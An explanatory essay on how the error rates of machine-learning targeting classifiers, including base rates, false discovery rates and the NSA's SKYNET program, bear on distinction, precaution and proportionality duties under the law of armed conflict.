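# How error rates of machine-learning classifiers should enter proportionality and precaution judgments in war

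## The legal duties and the ways a classifier can be wrong

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits whom and what the parties to a war may attack and how much harm to civilians they may accept when they do. States agreed on the main treaty rules about targeting in 1977, decades before machine learning was used in war. Armed forces now use programs that score large numbers of people or objects from recorded data and propose some of them as targets. Some of those proposals are wrong, and lawyers disagree about how a commander who knows roughly what share of them are wrong must take that into account.

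Suppose a commander receives a list of 100 names produced by a classifier, a program that assigns people or objects to classes such as fighter or civilian. The classifier used phone records and similar data. Checks on earlier lists suggest that it would be unlawful to attack about ten of the people named, but the list doesn't show which ten. The classifier is part of a decision-support system, which proposes targets and leaves the final decision to a human. The commander can order attacks on all 100 people, have analysts investigate some of them further, or discard the list.

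### Lawful targets

*Additional Protocol I of 1977* contains most of the rules on attacks in wars between states. Under it, members of a state's armed forces are combatants, apart from medical personnel and chaplains. The enemy may attack combatants because of that status, whatever they are doing, unless they have surrendered, fallen into enemy hands or become too badly hurt to defend themselves. Everyone else is a civilian, and civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

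Organised armed groups fit this scheme badly. Their members often wear no uniform, and states disagree about which members an opponent may attack. Schmitt (2024), in *Naval War College situation*, explains that the United States and Israel consider every member a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the most influential humanitarian organisation in this body of law, treats members as civilians unless they have a "continuous combat function", roughly a standing role that consists of fighting. For example, a group's full-time bookkeeper is a lawful target under the American and Israeli view but a civilian under the ICRC's.

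The ICRC and the United States disagree in a similar way about civilians who take part in hostilities from time to time. The ICRC holds that these civilians regain protection from attack between hostile acts, which critics call the revolving door. The United States holds that people with a pattern of participation regain protection only if they stop for good. The two also differ on which acts count as participation. The ICRC excludes making improvised explosive devices, while the American test includes acts that effectively and substantially add to an enemy's ability to fight.

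These disputes change the number of errors on the list. If fifteen of the ninety "correct" names belong to members with no fighting role, the list contains ten mistakes under the American reading and twenty-five under the ICRC's. So two armed forces could run the same program on the same population and honestly report different error rates. A correct name can also become an error later, because a civilian who was a lawful target on the day the program ran may have regained protection by the day of the attack.

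### The four rules

Under the basic rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties must "at all times" distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 adds that civilians must not be the object of attack, and it prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a method that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. None of these provisions contains a tolerance for error, numerical or otherwise.

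The doubt rule covers uncertainty about status. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, when it is unclear whether the enemy is using them for military action. How much doubt triggers the rule is disputed, though Schmitt notes that the law does not require absolute certainty.

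Article 57 governs precautions, and its first concrete duty bears most directly on a list of names. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object and that the Protocol does not otherwise forbid the attack. They must also choose weapons and tactics with a view to avoiding, or at least minimising, incidental harm to civilians. If it turns out that the target is not a military objective, the force must call off or suspend the attack, so the duty continues after the commander gives the order.

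The Protocol does not define "feasible". The usual definition, which Schmitt takes from the American military manual, is "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. Military considerations include danger to the attacking force. Lawyers assess the commander's decision on the information available when it was made. Quéguiner, who has written on precautions in attack, considers the rules clear standards of conduct despite their flexible wording, which allows for inevitable mistakes and misjudgements.

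Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, examines how far verification must go in a doubtful case from the intelligence officer's perspective. Voss draws on the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, according to which planners with even slight doubt must call for additional information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. Voss adds that collecting more may not be feasible in the circumstances. A commander still must know enough about the intelligence to recognise when more is needed.

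Proportionality limits the harm that an attack on a lawful target may do to civilians. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) prohibit an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker must forecast both the harm and the advantage, and neither article gives a unit for comparing them. Schmitt reads "excessive" as a significant imbalance between harm and advantage, so an attack does not become unlawful merely because expected harm slightly exceeds expected advantage, and the advantage has to be identifiable rather than speculative.

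According to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The Protocol applies as a treaty only to international armed conflicts, which excludes most wars between a state and an armed group.

Customary law, which binds states because they generally follow its rules as a matter of legal obligation, fills much of both gaps. The ICRC identified 161 customary rules of humanitarian law in a study and found that at least 136 also apply in non-international conflicts. Schmitt treats distinction and proportionality as custom in both kinds of war, and the duty to verify has a customary counterpart. Custom does not clearly match the Protocol on every point, however. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions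 but does not regard the word "all" in "all feasible precautions" as custom, and it is hard to show that the Protocol's general requirement of "constant care" to spare civilians binds states outside the treaty in those terms.

The doubt rule has the least settled legal status. *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan, Lieber Institute, 2025) argues that states generally accept the rule as custom but differ over its scope. The American manual used to deny that any such customary rule existed, but its latest edition says commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The United States, the most important state outside the treaty, has therefore moved close to the treaty text on whether a presumption exists.

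### One attack, in order

The rules apply in sequence to a single attack. The commander first verifies the target's status as far as feasible and, if doubt remains, presumes that the target is civilian. The commander then chooses the weapon, timing and tactics that will reduce harm to others. In Schmitt's account, the lawfulness of the attack depends on proportionality only after the target qualifies and the precautions are in place.

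The ten wrong names fall under the first duty in this sequence, so a commander who weighs them against military advantage is wrongly applying the last one, proportionality. Proportionality ordinarily concerns people near the target, such as a family in the next flat. A large military advantage can make their expected deaths lawful, but no advantage makes it lawful to aim at someone the commander knows to be a civilian, and Article 57(5) rules out reading any of the precautions as permission to do so.

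Armed forces organise this work in a repeating procedure called the targeting cycle. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) relates the use of classifiers to the American and NATO versions. In the development phase, planners decide which people or objects qualify as lawful targets, either individually or as a class, such as all active members of an armed group. An engagement then has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Forces use the classifier in the first two steps to sort individuals into the class that planners have already declared lawful to target. On this account, the target list enters the cycle after the legal decision about the class and before the decision to strike any one person.

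With a list, the force has to classify a person correctly from data and then find that same person. Older procedures did not normally need the second step. Soldiers who meet an armed man on a road have to decide whether he belongs to the enemy group, but they do not need to know his name. Either step can fail without the other. Wolf recalls the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, which happened because the attackers mistook the embassy for a different building. A figure of ten wrong names in 100 covers only classification mistakes. It does not include cases where the force confuses a correctly listed person with a neighbour or a relative who has borrowed their phone.

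### From records to a list

A classifier works on features, the recorded traits of a person or object. Wolf distinguishes features that settle the legal question from features that only correlate with the answer. If an opponent has judged certain people to be targets because they transport munitions for an armed group, a sensor that detects this activity is detecting the fact that makes them targets. Soldiers, however, are lawful targets because they belong to the armed forces. Their uniform is a proxy feature, which correlates with being a lawful target but does not make the wearer one. Where both armies enforce the wearing of uniforms, the correlation is so close that the exceptions hardly matter.

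When an armed group wears no uniforms, no single trait is nearly that reliable, so developers combine many weak ones. Press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system whose use and workings are disputed, mention traits such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phone or address. Wolf illustrates the principle with invented numbers. A person who shows all ten of a set of weak proxies might have a 90% probability of belonging to the group, and one who shows nine of them an 80% or 75% probability, depending on which is missing. A trait that counts strongly against membership could lower the probability to 0.1%.

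The program learns how to weigh the features from training labels. Developers supply records of people already marked as members or non-members, and the program searches for the combinations of features that best separate the two groups. The labels are human judgements and include human mistakes. If intelligence officers marked everyone on an armed group's payroll as a fighter, the program will learn to find people who resemble those on the payroll, including bookkeepers. It may still score very well when tested against other labels from the same officers, because such a test measures agreement with the officers rather than with the law.

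For each new person the program produces a score, often a number between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 100. A score of 90 can be read as a 90% chance of being a lawful target only after someone has compared the scores with known cases. The armed force then sets a threshold, the score above which a name goes on the list, and so decides which mistakes to accept. In another of Wolf's examples, people who show every proxy feature are targets with 99% probability, but only half of all actual targets show every feature, so a force that requires every feature misses the other half. If it accepts people who show 90% of the features, it lists more fighters but also more civilians.

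### The table of errors

The classifier's mistakes are easiest to see by looking at everyone it scored. Suppose the classifier behind the commander's list scored 2,000 people, of whom 150 were in fact lawful targets. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Lawful target | Not a lawful target | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **On the list** | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 100 |
| **Not on the list** | 60 (false negatives) | 1,840 (true negatives) | 1,900 |
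| **Total** | 150 | 1,850 | 2,000 |

Statisticians derive several measures from such a table, and they differ in what they divide by.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---:|
| False-positive rate | Share of all people who are not lawful targets that the classifier wrongly flags | 10 ÷ 1,850 ≈ 0.5% |
| False discovery rate | Share of the flagged names that are wrong | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
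| Precision | Share of the flagged names that are lawful targets | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Recall | Share of all lawful targets that the classifier flags | 90 ÷ 150 = 60% |

Precision and the false discovery rate always add to 100%. The false discovery rate and the false-positive rate are both based on the same ten people, but in this example the false discovery rate is almost twenty times the false-positive rate. The gap depends on the base rate, the share of lawful targets in the whole scored population, which is 7.5% here. A supplier could also truthfully report that the program classified 96.5% of people correctly, largely because it left off the list 1,840 people who did not belong on it.

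The false discovery rate is the relevant figure for a commander who already has the list. It gives the chance that a name picked at random from the list is wrong, if this list resembles the ones on which analysts measured the rate. The false-positive rate matters more to the people living in the area, because it gives the average risk that someone who is not a lawful target will be listed. Recall measures military usefulness. A classifier with a recall of 60% misses 60 of the 150 lawful targets, even if every name on the list is correct.

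Writers on the subject sometimes confuse these measures. Wolf defines the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which a method wrongly classifies people who are not targets, which is the false-positive rate in the table. A few pages later, Wolf uses the same phrase for a system in which two out of ten proposed targets are wrong, which is a false discovery rate. Wolf's argument still holds, because lowering either rate spares civilians if all else stays equal. But the difference is too large to ignore in a legal judgment about a particular list. If an official reports a "10% error rate" without naming the denominator, the commander cannot tell whether ten of the 100 names are wrong or many more.

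### Where the number could enter the law

Voss distinguishes two ways civilians die in attacks. In the first, the commander strikes a real military objective after judging that the incidental harm is necessary and not excessive. In the second, the commander has misunderstood the situation. The leading example is misidentification, an attack on a civilian or civilian object in the belief that it is a lawful target. The proportionality rule clearly covers bystanders, such as a family in the flat next to the target. It is much less clear whether "incidental loss of civilian life" also covers the death of a civilian the commander aimed at by mistake.

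The 10% error rate on the commander's list could therefore enter the legal judgment at different points. Under distinction, it might measure the doubt about each name. Under precautions, it would help show how much further checking is justified despite the military disadvantage of doing it. Under proportionality, it could serve as a forecast of ten wrongful deaths, to be weighed against the advantage of striking ninety fighters. Or the number might have no place in the judgment, because the commander has to decide about each person on the evidence about that person.

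## How base rates turn a small false-positive rate into many wrong names

The commander needs the false discovery rate, but developers can more easily estimate the false-positive rate, by running the classifier on people they believe to be civilians. Calculating the false discovery rate from the false-positive rate also requires the recall and the base rate of lawful targets in the scored population, and in war the base rate is often little more than a guess.

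### From one rate to the other

Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f, and suppose the classifier scores N people. N × b of them are lawful targets, and the classifier flags a share r of these, which makes N × b × r right names. The other N × (1 − b) people are not lawful targets. The classifier flags a share f of them, which makes N × (1 − b) × f wrong names. Precision is the number of right names divided by the number of all names, and N cancels out:

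precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability that the classifier flags a fighter into the probability that a flagged person is a fighter. People easily confuse the two.

In a hypothetical territory with 1,000,000 adults, 20,000 are fighters and lawful targets. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 16,000 of the fighters. It also flags 1% of the other 980,000 adults, which is 9,800 people, so about 38% of the list is wrong. If the territory had only 2,000 fighters, the same classifier, still with a false-positive rate of 1%, would flag 1,600 of them and 9,980 other people, and about 86% of the list would be wrong.

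The calculation is easier in odds. The ratio of right names to wrong names equals the ratio of fighters to other people in the population, multiplied by r ÷ f, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Here the likelihood ratio is 80, because the classifier is 80 times as likely to flag a fighter as to flag anyone else. Other people outnumber the 20,000 fighters 49 to 1, so the list contains 80 right names for every 49 wrong ones.

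Most of the recent statistical work on this problem concerns courts and surveillance rather than war. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how strong a signal is needed from the tools American courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence before trial. At a base rate of 2%, the likelihood ratio must reach 49 for half the flags to be right and 441 for 90% to be right. At a base rate of 1%, it must reach 99 and 891. To reach 90% precision in the territory with 20,000 fighters, the classifier's false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.18% with no loss of recall.

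Pollanen estimates that the court tools achieve likelihood ratios of only about 2 to 6. That estimate doesn't apply to targeting, because the court tools predict what someone will do, mostly from criminal records, while a targeting classifier is meant to detect something already true of a person and may have far richer data. The formula still applies, because it holds for any method of sorting people into two classes, including human judgment.

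The accuracy of the commander's list of 100 names depended on the population the classifier scored. The classifier flagged 60% of lawful targets and about 0.54% of everyone else, a likelihood ratio of 111. It reached 90% precision because 7.5% of the people it scored were lawful targets. In the territory with 20,000 fighters among a million adults (2%), about 31% of the names it flagged would be wrong.

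The same thing happens with software that detects AI-written essays. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of the essays are AI-written, only about 16% of the flags are right, compared with 95% if half are AI-written.

### Moving the threshold

A force that finds too many wrong names on its list can raise the threshold. The table shows invented results for one classifier at three thresholds. The counts assume 20,000 fighters among a million adults. The last column shows the share of listed names that would be wrong if there were only 2,000 fighters.

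| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Fighters listed | Fighters missed | Wrong names | Wrong share | Wrong share with 2,000 fighters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 50% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 980 | 9% | 50% |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 16,000 | 4,000 | 9,800 | 38% | 86% |
| Loose | 90% | 3% | 18,000 | 2,000 | 29,400 | 62% | 94% |

Going from the middle threshold to the strict one removes nine in ten of the wrong names, but it also removes 6,000 fighters, who can go on attacking soldiers and civilians. No threshold avoids both kinds of mistake unless the classifier separates the two groups perfectly.

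The share of wrong names varies within a list. Lowering the threshold from strict to middle adds 14,820 names, about 60% of which are wrong. Lowering it again to loose adds another 21,600, of which 91% are wrong. So when a commander uses the middle list, 38% of the names are wrong overall, but nine in ten are right near the top and most are wrong near the bottom.

Listing only people who show many suspicious traits at once can still produce many wrong names, as Pollanen (2025) explains in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*. Suppose a system records 1,000 traits, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of showing each one. The chance that an innocent person shows 15 particular traits, chosen in advance, is around one in 10 to the power of 35. But if the system flags people for any 15 of the 1,000, vastly more combinations can trigger an alert. The probability rises to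 about 0.0226%, which means 226 false alerts in a city of one million innocent people.

Collecting more data can make the list worse. If the system in this example records 2,000 traits and still flags anyone who shows 15, an innocent person's risk of being flagged rises to about 8%, which would put more than 80,000 innocent people in the same city on the list. Pollanen's model counts every trait equally and assumes that traits occur independently. A trained classifier gives traits different weights, and its operators can reset the threshold when they add data, so the model doesn't describe any particular military system. It does show that many matching traits are weaker evidence than they seem when the system checks for thousands.

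### Changing who is searched for, and where

Armed forces also change the base rate when they change whom they search for. Extending the search to lower-ranking members has two opposite effects. The first is that the base rate rises, because there are more people to find. Suppose the invented territory also contains 20,000 junior members of the armed group, and the force counts them as lawful targets. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the classifier would list 32,000 right names and 9,600 wrong ones, and the share of wrong names would fall from 38% to 23%.

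Junior members are probably harder to distinguish from their neighbours, because they may have ordinary jobs and little contact with the leadership. If the force has to accept a false-positive rate of 3% to keep recall at 80%, the list will contain 28,800 people who don't belong to the group, and 47% of the names will be wrong. If the junior members have no fighting role and the ICRC's reading of the legal definition is correct, the 16,000 of them on the list are errors too, and about 74% of the names are wrong.

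Searching a wider population usually lowers the base rate, because forces tend to start where they expect the most fighters. Suppose the force adds a neighbouring region with another million adults, only 2,000 of them fighters. It finds 1,600 more fighters, but the number of wrong names roughly doubles, from 9,800 to 19,780, and they now make up more than half of the combined list.

Narrowing the search to an area where fighters are more common lowers the share of wrong names. Suppose other intelligence shows that 10,000 of the fighters live in a district of 50,000 adults. The classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate then lists 8,000 fighters there and 400 other people, so under 5% of the names are wrong. The extra accuracy comes entirely from the intelligence that identified the district.

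### SKYNET

The best-documented real case is SKYNET, a program in which analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders from Pakistani phone records. The Intercept (2015) published slides about the program that Edward Snowden had leaked.

The main presentation, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), describes a search of about 55 million "selectors" seen in Pakistan. These were phone and SIM identifiers, so they correspond only roughly to people. The analysts used 80 features of each phone's movements and communications to look for phones with patterns similar to those of known couriers' phones.

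The analysts had only seven known courier phones, each identified by a phone number paired with a SIM identity. To test a method, they held out one pair, trained the classifier on the remaining six and a random sample of 100,000 other Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the held-out pair. They repeated this for all seven pairs. They assumed that none of the phones in the random sample belonged to a target.

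Their simplest method compared each phone with the average courier. When set to miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% or 43% of the other phones, depending on which features it used. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reduced these false alarms to 0.18% while still missing half the couriers. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008%.

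Among 55 million phones, the classifier would flag 99,000 at a rate of 0.18% and 4,400 at 0.008%. These totals would include any real couriers it found, because the test treated every randomly drawn phone as innocent. The classifier misses half of all couriers, so Pakistan would need 4,400 courier phones for it to find 2,200 and be right about half of the shorter list. With 1,000 courier phones, it would find 500, and about 89% of that list would be wrong.

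The analysts could also look only at the highest scores. Of the top 500 phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning under surveillance. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one, so the program was picking up a real pattern. However, this check compares the classifier with the agency's earlier suspicions, which may have been wrong. It also doesn't show who was using the other 479 phones.

One of the top matches shows how a classifier can correctly detect courier-like behaviour in someone who is not a courier. Of the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the NSA thought the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide called him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders, and his work required the kind of contacts and travel that the program associated with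 couriers. The Intercept pointed out that Zaidan already had a watch-list number, so the suspicion probably didn't start with SKYNET. The NSA declined to explain the listing or answer questions about the program.

### Was the test any good?

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the NSA's testing. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports his objections that the agency had very few known terrorists to learn from and that its results would be worthless if it had trained and tested on the same records. According to the slides, the analysts held out each of the seven courier phones before testing on it, so they did not reuse those records. Ball told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate.

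This criticism is much harder to answer. With seven test cases, "missing half" means finding three or four. If a classifier finds four of the seven, its true recall could plausibly be between about 18% and 90%. The improved false alarm rate of 0.008% is also based on few cases, just eight phones out of 100,000. By chance alone, the number flagged nationwide could be 1,900 or 8,700 instead of 4,400.

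Another problem is that the analysts added only phones with "interesting" travel patterns to the training examples, so they chose these phones partly for a trait that the classifier itself measures. It's unclear from the slides whether the same phones were also test cases. If they were, some of the improvement comes from how the analysts chose them.

### Leads and targets

Defenders of the program reply that SKYNET produced leads for analysts to investigate. A living courier is useful to an intelligence agency because he may lead it to the people he works for, as one did in the search for bin Laden. A second NSA presentation that The Intercept published lists the courier models among many tools, including travel patterns and common contacts, with a "human in the loop" to evaluate the results. No public evidence shows that any strike rested on a SKYNET score alone. Just Security's *How Should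 International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it much more likely that such analysis was one of several sources behind targeting decisions.

The same disagreement had come up years earlier. Schneier's *Terrorists, Data, Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006) presented Floyd Rudmin's calculation about NSA surveillance inside the United States. Rudmin assumed that there were 1,000 terrorists among 300 million people, and that the system would flag 40% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Only 1.3% of the people flagged would be terrorists, so Rudmin concluded that the system was useless.

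Several of Schneier's readers objected that such a list could be very useful. In the example, a randomly chosen person has a one in 300,000 chance of being a terrorist, while a flagged person has a one in 76 chance, so investigators could check 76 people for each terrorist. They were right that low precision alone doesn't make a list useless. Its value depends on what happens to the people it wrongly flags, and a discreet background check does far less harm than an arrest or a missile.

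SKYNET shows that even a classifier that wrongly flags only eight people in 100,000 will produce thousands of wrong names in a population of 55 million if real targets are rare. Someone then has to distinguish the couriers from the journalists and traders who travel the same roads, using information that isn't already in the score. SKYNET doesn't prove that the United States killed thousands of people because of a faulty program, although some coverage implied this.

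Treating the score as a lead does not remove its uncertainty from later decisions. As Just Security notes, informants and observers on the ground make mistakes too, so there is no obvious legal reason to treat a classifier as a different kind of source. The weight people give it is what matters. Even a classifier that identified couriers without error could list people whom the law protects, since a link to a terrorist network does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

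### What else a test figure leaves out

Bayes' rule gives the right answer only if the recall and false-positive rate from the test still hold where the force uses the classifier, and they may not if the people in the test were unrepresentative. In early experiments with the simple method, described in the NSA's slides, the error rate was between 10% and 20% at the setting where false alarms and misses were equally common. Performance became "much worse" when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. It is easier to distinguish a courier from people in general than from other people who live and travel in the same region.

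The known targets can be unrepresentative too. An agency knows only the couriers it has found, and those who avoided detection may use their phones differently. If they do, recall measured on the known couriers is too high.

Missing data also affects estimates of civilian harm. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) discusses a reported Israeli program that used signals from nearby cell towers to count the civilians in an area. According to the report, the program did not account for phones that were off or out of power, or for children who had no phone. A commander relying on this count would underestimate the number of people at risk, especially in families with several small children.

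Accuracy can also fall after testing. Colijn and Podar (2025) warn in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that classifiers become less accurate when the training data no longer match the situation, such as when uniforms or legal definitions change. Phone data have a similar weakness because civilians displaced by war often change their addresses and phones, two of the traits that Lavender uses, according to press reports. If displacement doubled the false-positive rate in the invented territory from 1% to 2%, the number of wrong names would rise to 19,600, or 55% of the list.

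Military success can have a similar effect without any change in the classifier. If half of the 20,000 fighters die, flee or give up, and the recall and false-positive rate stay the same, a new run flags 8,000 fighters and 9,900 other people. About 55% of the names on the list are again wrong. A false discovery rate measured in the first month of a war may therefore be far too low by the sixth month.

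Individual scores can also mislead. A classifier is calibrated if a score of 90 means a 90% chance. Developers sometimes train on samples with equal numbers of fighters and civilians, because a program learns little from a sample with few fighters. If 90% of the people who score 90 in such a sample are fighters, that score multiplies the odds that a person is a fighter by nine. In a territory where other people outnumber fighters 49 to 1, the same score gives odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%.

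Developers can correct the scores if they have a good estimate of the base rate. Pollanen proves that this recalibration doesn't make the classifier any better at telling the groups apart. If it leaves everyone in the same order, the same people remain above the corresponding threshold, so the same number are wrongly named. Recalibration can still help a commander, who learns that a score of 90 means a 16% probability and can raise the threshold or order more checks.

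Finally, errors can cluster. Pollanen gives the example of two neighbourhoods, each with 100,000 innocent people, and a system that flags anyone who shows at least three of 100 traits. Surveillance is heavier in one neighbourhood, so each trait turns up by chance in 2% of its residents' records, compared with 0.5% in the other. The system wrongly flags about 1,400 people in the lightly watched neighbourhood and 32,300 in the heavily watched one, which is about 23 times as many, although each trait is only four times as likely to appear there.

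These figures are calculated, but data from COMPAS, an American court tool, show a similar pattern. Pollanen found that Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants and 2.9 times the false-positive rate for predictions of violence. Pollanen does not claim that the data prove surveillance was the cause. If heavier surveillance also uncovers more of the real offenders, that offsets some of the loss in precision, but only a small part in Pollanen's examples.

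Armed forces watch some districts much more closely than others, so their lists could have the same problem. Of the commander's 100 names, 80 might come from a lightly watched district and include two errors, while the other 20 come from a heavily watched district and include eight. The false discovery rate for the whole list is still 10%, but for names from the heavily watched district it is 40%.

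## The view that the law sets no numerical threshold of certainty

Suppose the commander learns that a name from the heavily watched district has a 40% chance of being wrong. The treaties set no threshold to compare that with, and many military lawyers think they shouldn't. In their view, the legal question is whether a reasonable commander would attack in the circumstances. Such a commander would consider the error rate along with the importance of the target, the time available and the other intelligence. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) gives a detailed version of this view.

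### The case against a fixed threshold

The negotiators of Additional Protocol I rejected two proposals to make the doubt rule more precise. Australia proposed presuming that people were civilians until their status was "otherwise established". Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted the presumption to last until there were reasonable grounds to think that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The adopted rule does not specify how much doubt triggers it. Schmitt and Schauss think the rule cannot prohibit every attack in which some doubt remains, because armies have always attacked targets they were not sure of.

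The rule does exclude attacks based on speculation. Bothe, Partsch and Solf, who took part in the negotiations, wrote in their commentary that attackers must act honestly on the information they have. Schmitt and Schauss know of no opposition to this minimum.

Above that minimum, they argue, a single level of certainty would fit neither military practice nor the balance between military necessity and humanity on which the law rests. Soldiers under fire would be unable to respond if they had to be as certain as a planner with a week to investigate, and the planner could stop investigating too early if held only to the soldiers' level.

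The ICRC has a narrower view than the United States of who may be attacked, but it doesn't give a number either. According to its 2009 guidance, the standard of doubt must reflect the certainty "that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances". These circumstances include the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacking force or protected people.

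This approach works best when a classifier is only one of several sources. Schmitt discusses the Israeli case in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), a post on Articles of War, the blog of West Point's Lieber Institute. He accepts press reports that Israel was using Gospel, a system that proposes targets, but treats the claim that it automatically recommends attacks on suspected militants' homes as an allegation. *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), on the same blog, cites Israeli experts who say Gospel and Lavender are used at the "very preliminary stages" of creating and authorising a target.

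If the experts are right, analysts gather much of the evidence after the system proposes a target, and the commander has to judge all of it together. But if a force attacks based on little more than the system's score, the error rate is nearly all the commander knows about the target's status.

### How much certainty a target requires

In Schmitt and Schauss's approach, attackers may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. They express this as an inequality, which they offer as a way of thinking rather than a sum for commanders to work out. An attack may go ahead if:

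value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of that harm

The desired effect is a change in the fighting, such as disrupting the enemy's command, rather than the target's death. Its probability is the product of three factors: the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the attack kills the target, and the strength of the link between the death and the desired effect. The second factor is lower if an insurgent leader is in a concrete building that he may survive in, and the third is lower if the group may quickly find an equally good replacement. On the other side of the inequality, the probability of unintended harm is the chance of misidentification multiplied by the chance that the attack kills the misidentified person. This calculation excludes harm to bystanders because that is assessed under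 proportionality.

The inequality has a simple consequence for a classifier that identifies people. The chance that the weapon kills is about the same whether the person is a fighter or a civilian, so it cancels out. Let p be the probability that the identification is correct, E the value of the desired effect, reduced to reflect how weakly the death is linked to it, and H the harm of mistakenly killing a civilian. The condition is then p × E > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as:

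p > H ÷ (E + H)

So the approach does imply a threshold, which differs for each target. p must exceed 90% if the effect is worth one-ninth as much as the harm, 50% if the two are worth the same, and 20% if the effect is worth four times as much as the harm.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the doubt rule, since someone with a 20% or 25% chance of being a fighter is probably a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss might reject the result because they oppose applying the formula mathematically. But the only fixed minimum they set is a ban on speculation, which would not exclude a 25% probability from a well-tested classifier.

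Schmitt had earlier supported a clearer minimum. In *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023), he recalls that in 2016 he, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman urged the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status in several situations. The presumption would apply, for example, when most of the evidence points to civilian status or when the officer is not "fairly confident" that the person is a lawful target. Under that minimum, even a very important target would not justify an attack at 25% certainty.

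### Uncertainty under the other rules

Uncertainty affects both sides of the proportionality judgment. Schmitt and Schauss weigh the harm to each bystander by its probability, and they reduce the military advantage by the chance that the attack will not achieve it. That chance includes misidentification, so if the target is 90% likely to be the right one, the expected advantage falls by a tenth.

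The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on the law of cyber operations, records a disagreement among its experts about how to count uncertain harm to civilians. If there is a 30% chance that ten civilians are in a building and would die in an attack on it, a minority of the experts would discount the harm for its uncertainty, in effect counting three deaths. The majority would count all ten if the attacker reasonably expected them to die, and none if the possibility was speculative. Schmitt and Schauss side with the minority. They argue that counting unlikely deaths in full would restrict attacks too much, while leaving them out would ignore a real risk to civilians.

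The duty to take precautions continues even after the attacker is certain enough about the target to attack. As long as the remaining doubt is more than speculative, the attacker must use any feasible means of resolving it. A force that knows ten of the 100 names on its target list are wrong, but not which ten, can't dismiss the doubt about any of them as speculation, so it must check each name further if that is feasible.

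Schmitt and Schauss consider a precaution infeasible only if its military cost is excessive compared with the civilian harm it might prevent. They treat warnings similarly, with a presumption in favour of giving them. Warning a person on a target list would usually defeat the purpose of the attack, because the person could flee.

The inequality for identifying targets makes an attack unlawful unless the expected gain is greater than the expected harm, while proportionality prohibits an attack only if the harm is excessive. A commander who accounts for the error rate when judging proportionality, instead of when identifying targets, can therefore justify more attacks in close cases.

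### Military doctrine

The American *Law of War Manual* has taken a similar approach since July 2023, when the Pentagon added the presumption of civilian status. Commanders may attack despite some doubt, but they must decide in good faith on the available information, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce the risk to civilians. What is reasonable may depend on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces and the expected military advantage.

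Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, writes in Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that commanders must make reasonable assessments based on the information they have "or reasonably should have" at the time. This test is stricter than good faith alone, which would excuse an honest commander who relied on a very inaccurate system. A commander who never asked for a classifier's error rate would struggle to meet Trumbull's test if the figure was available.

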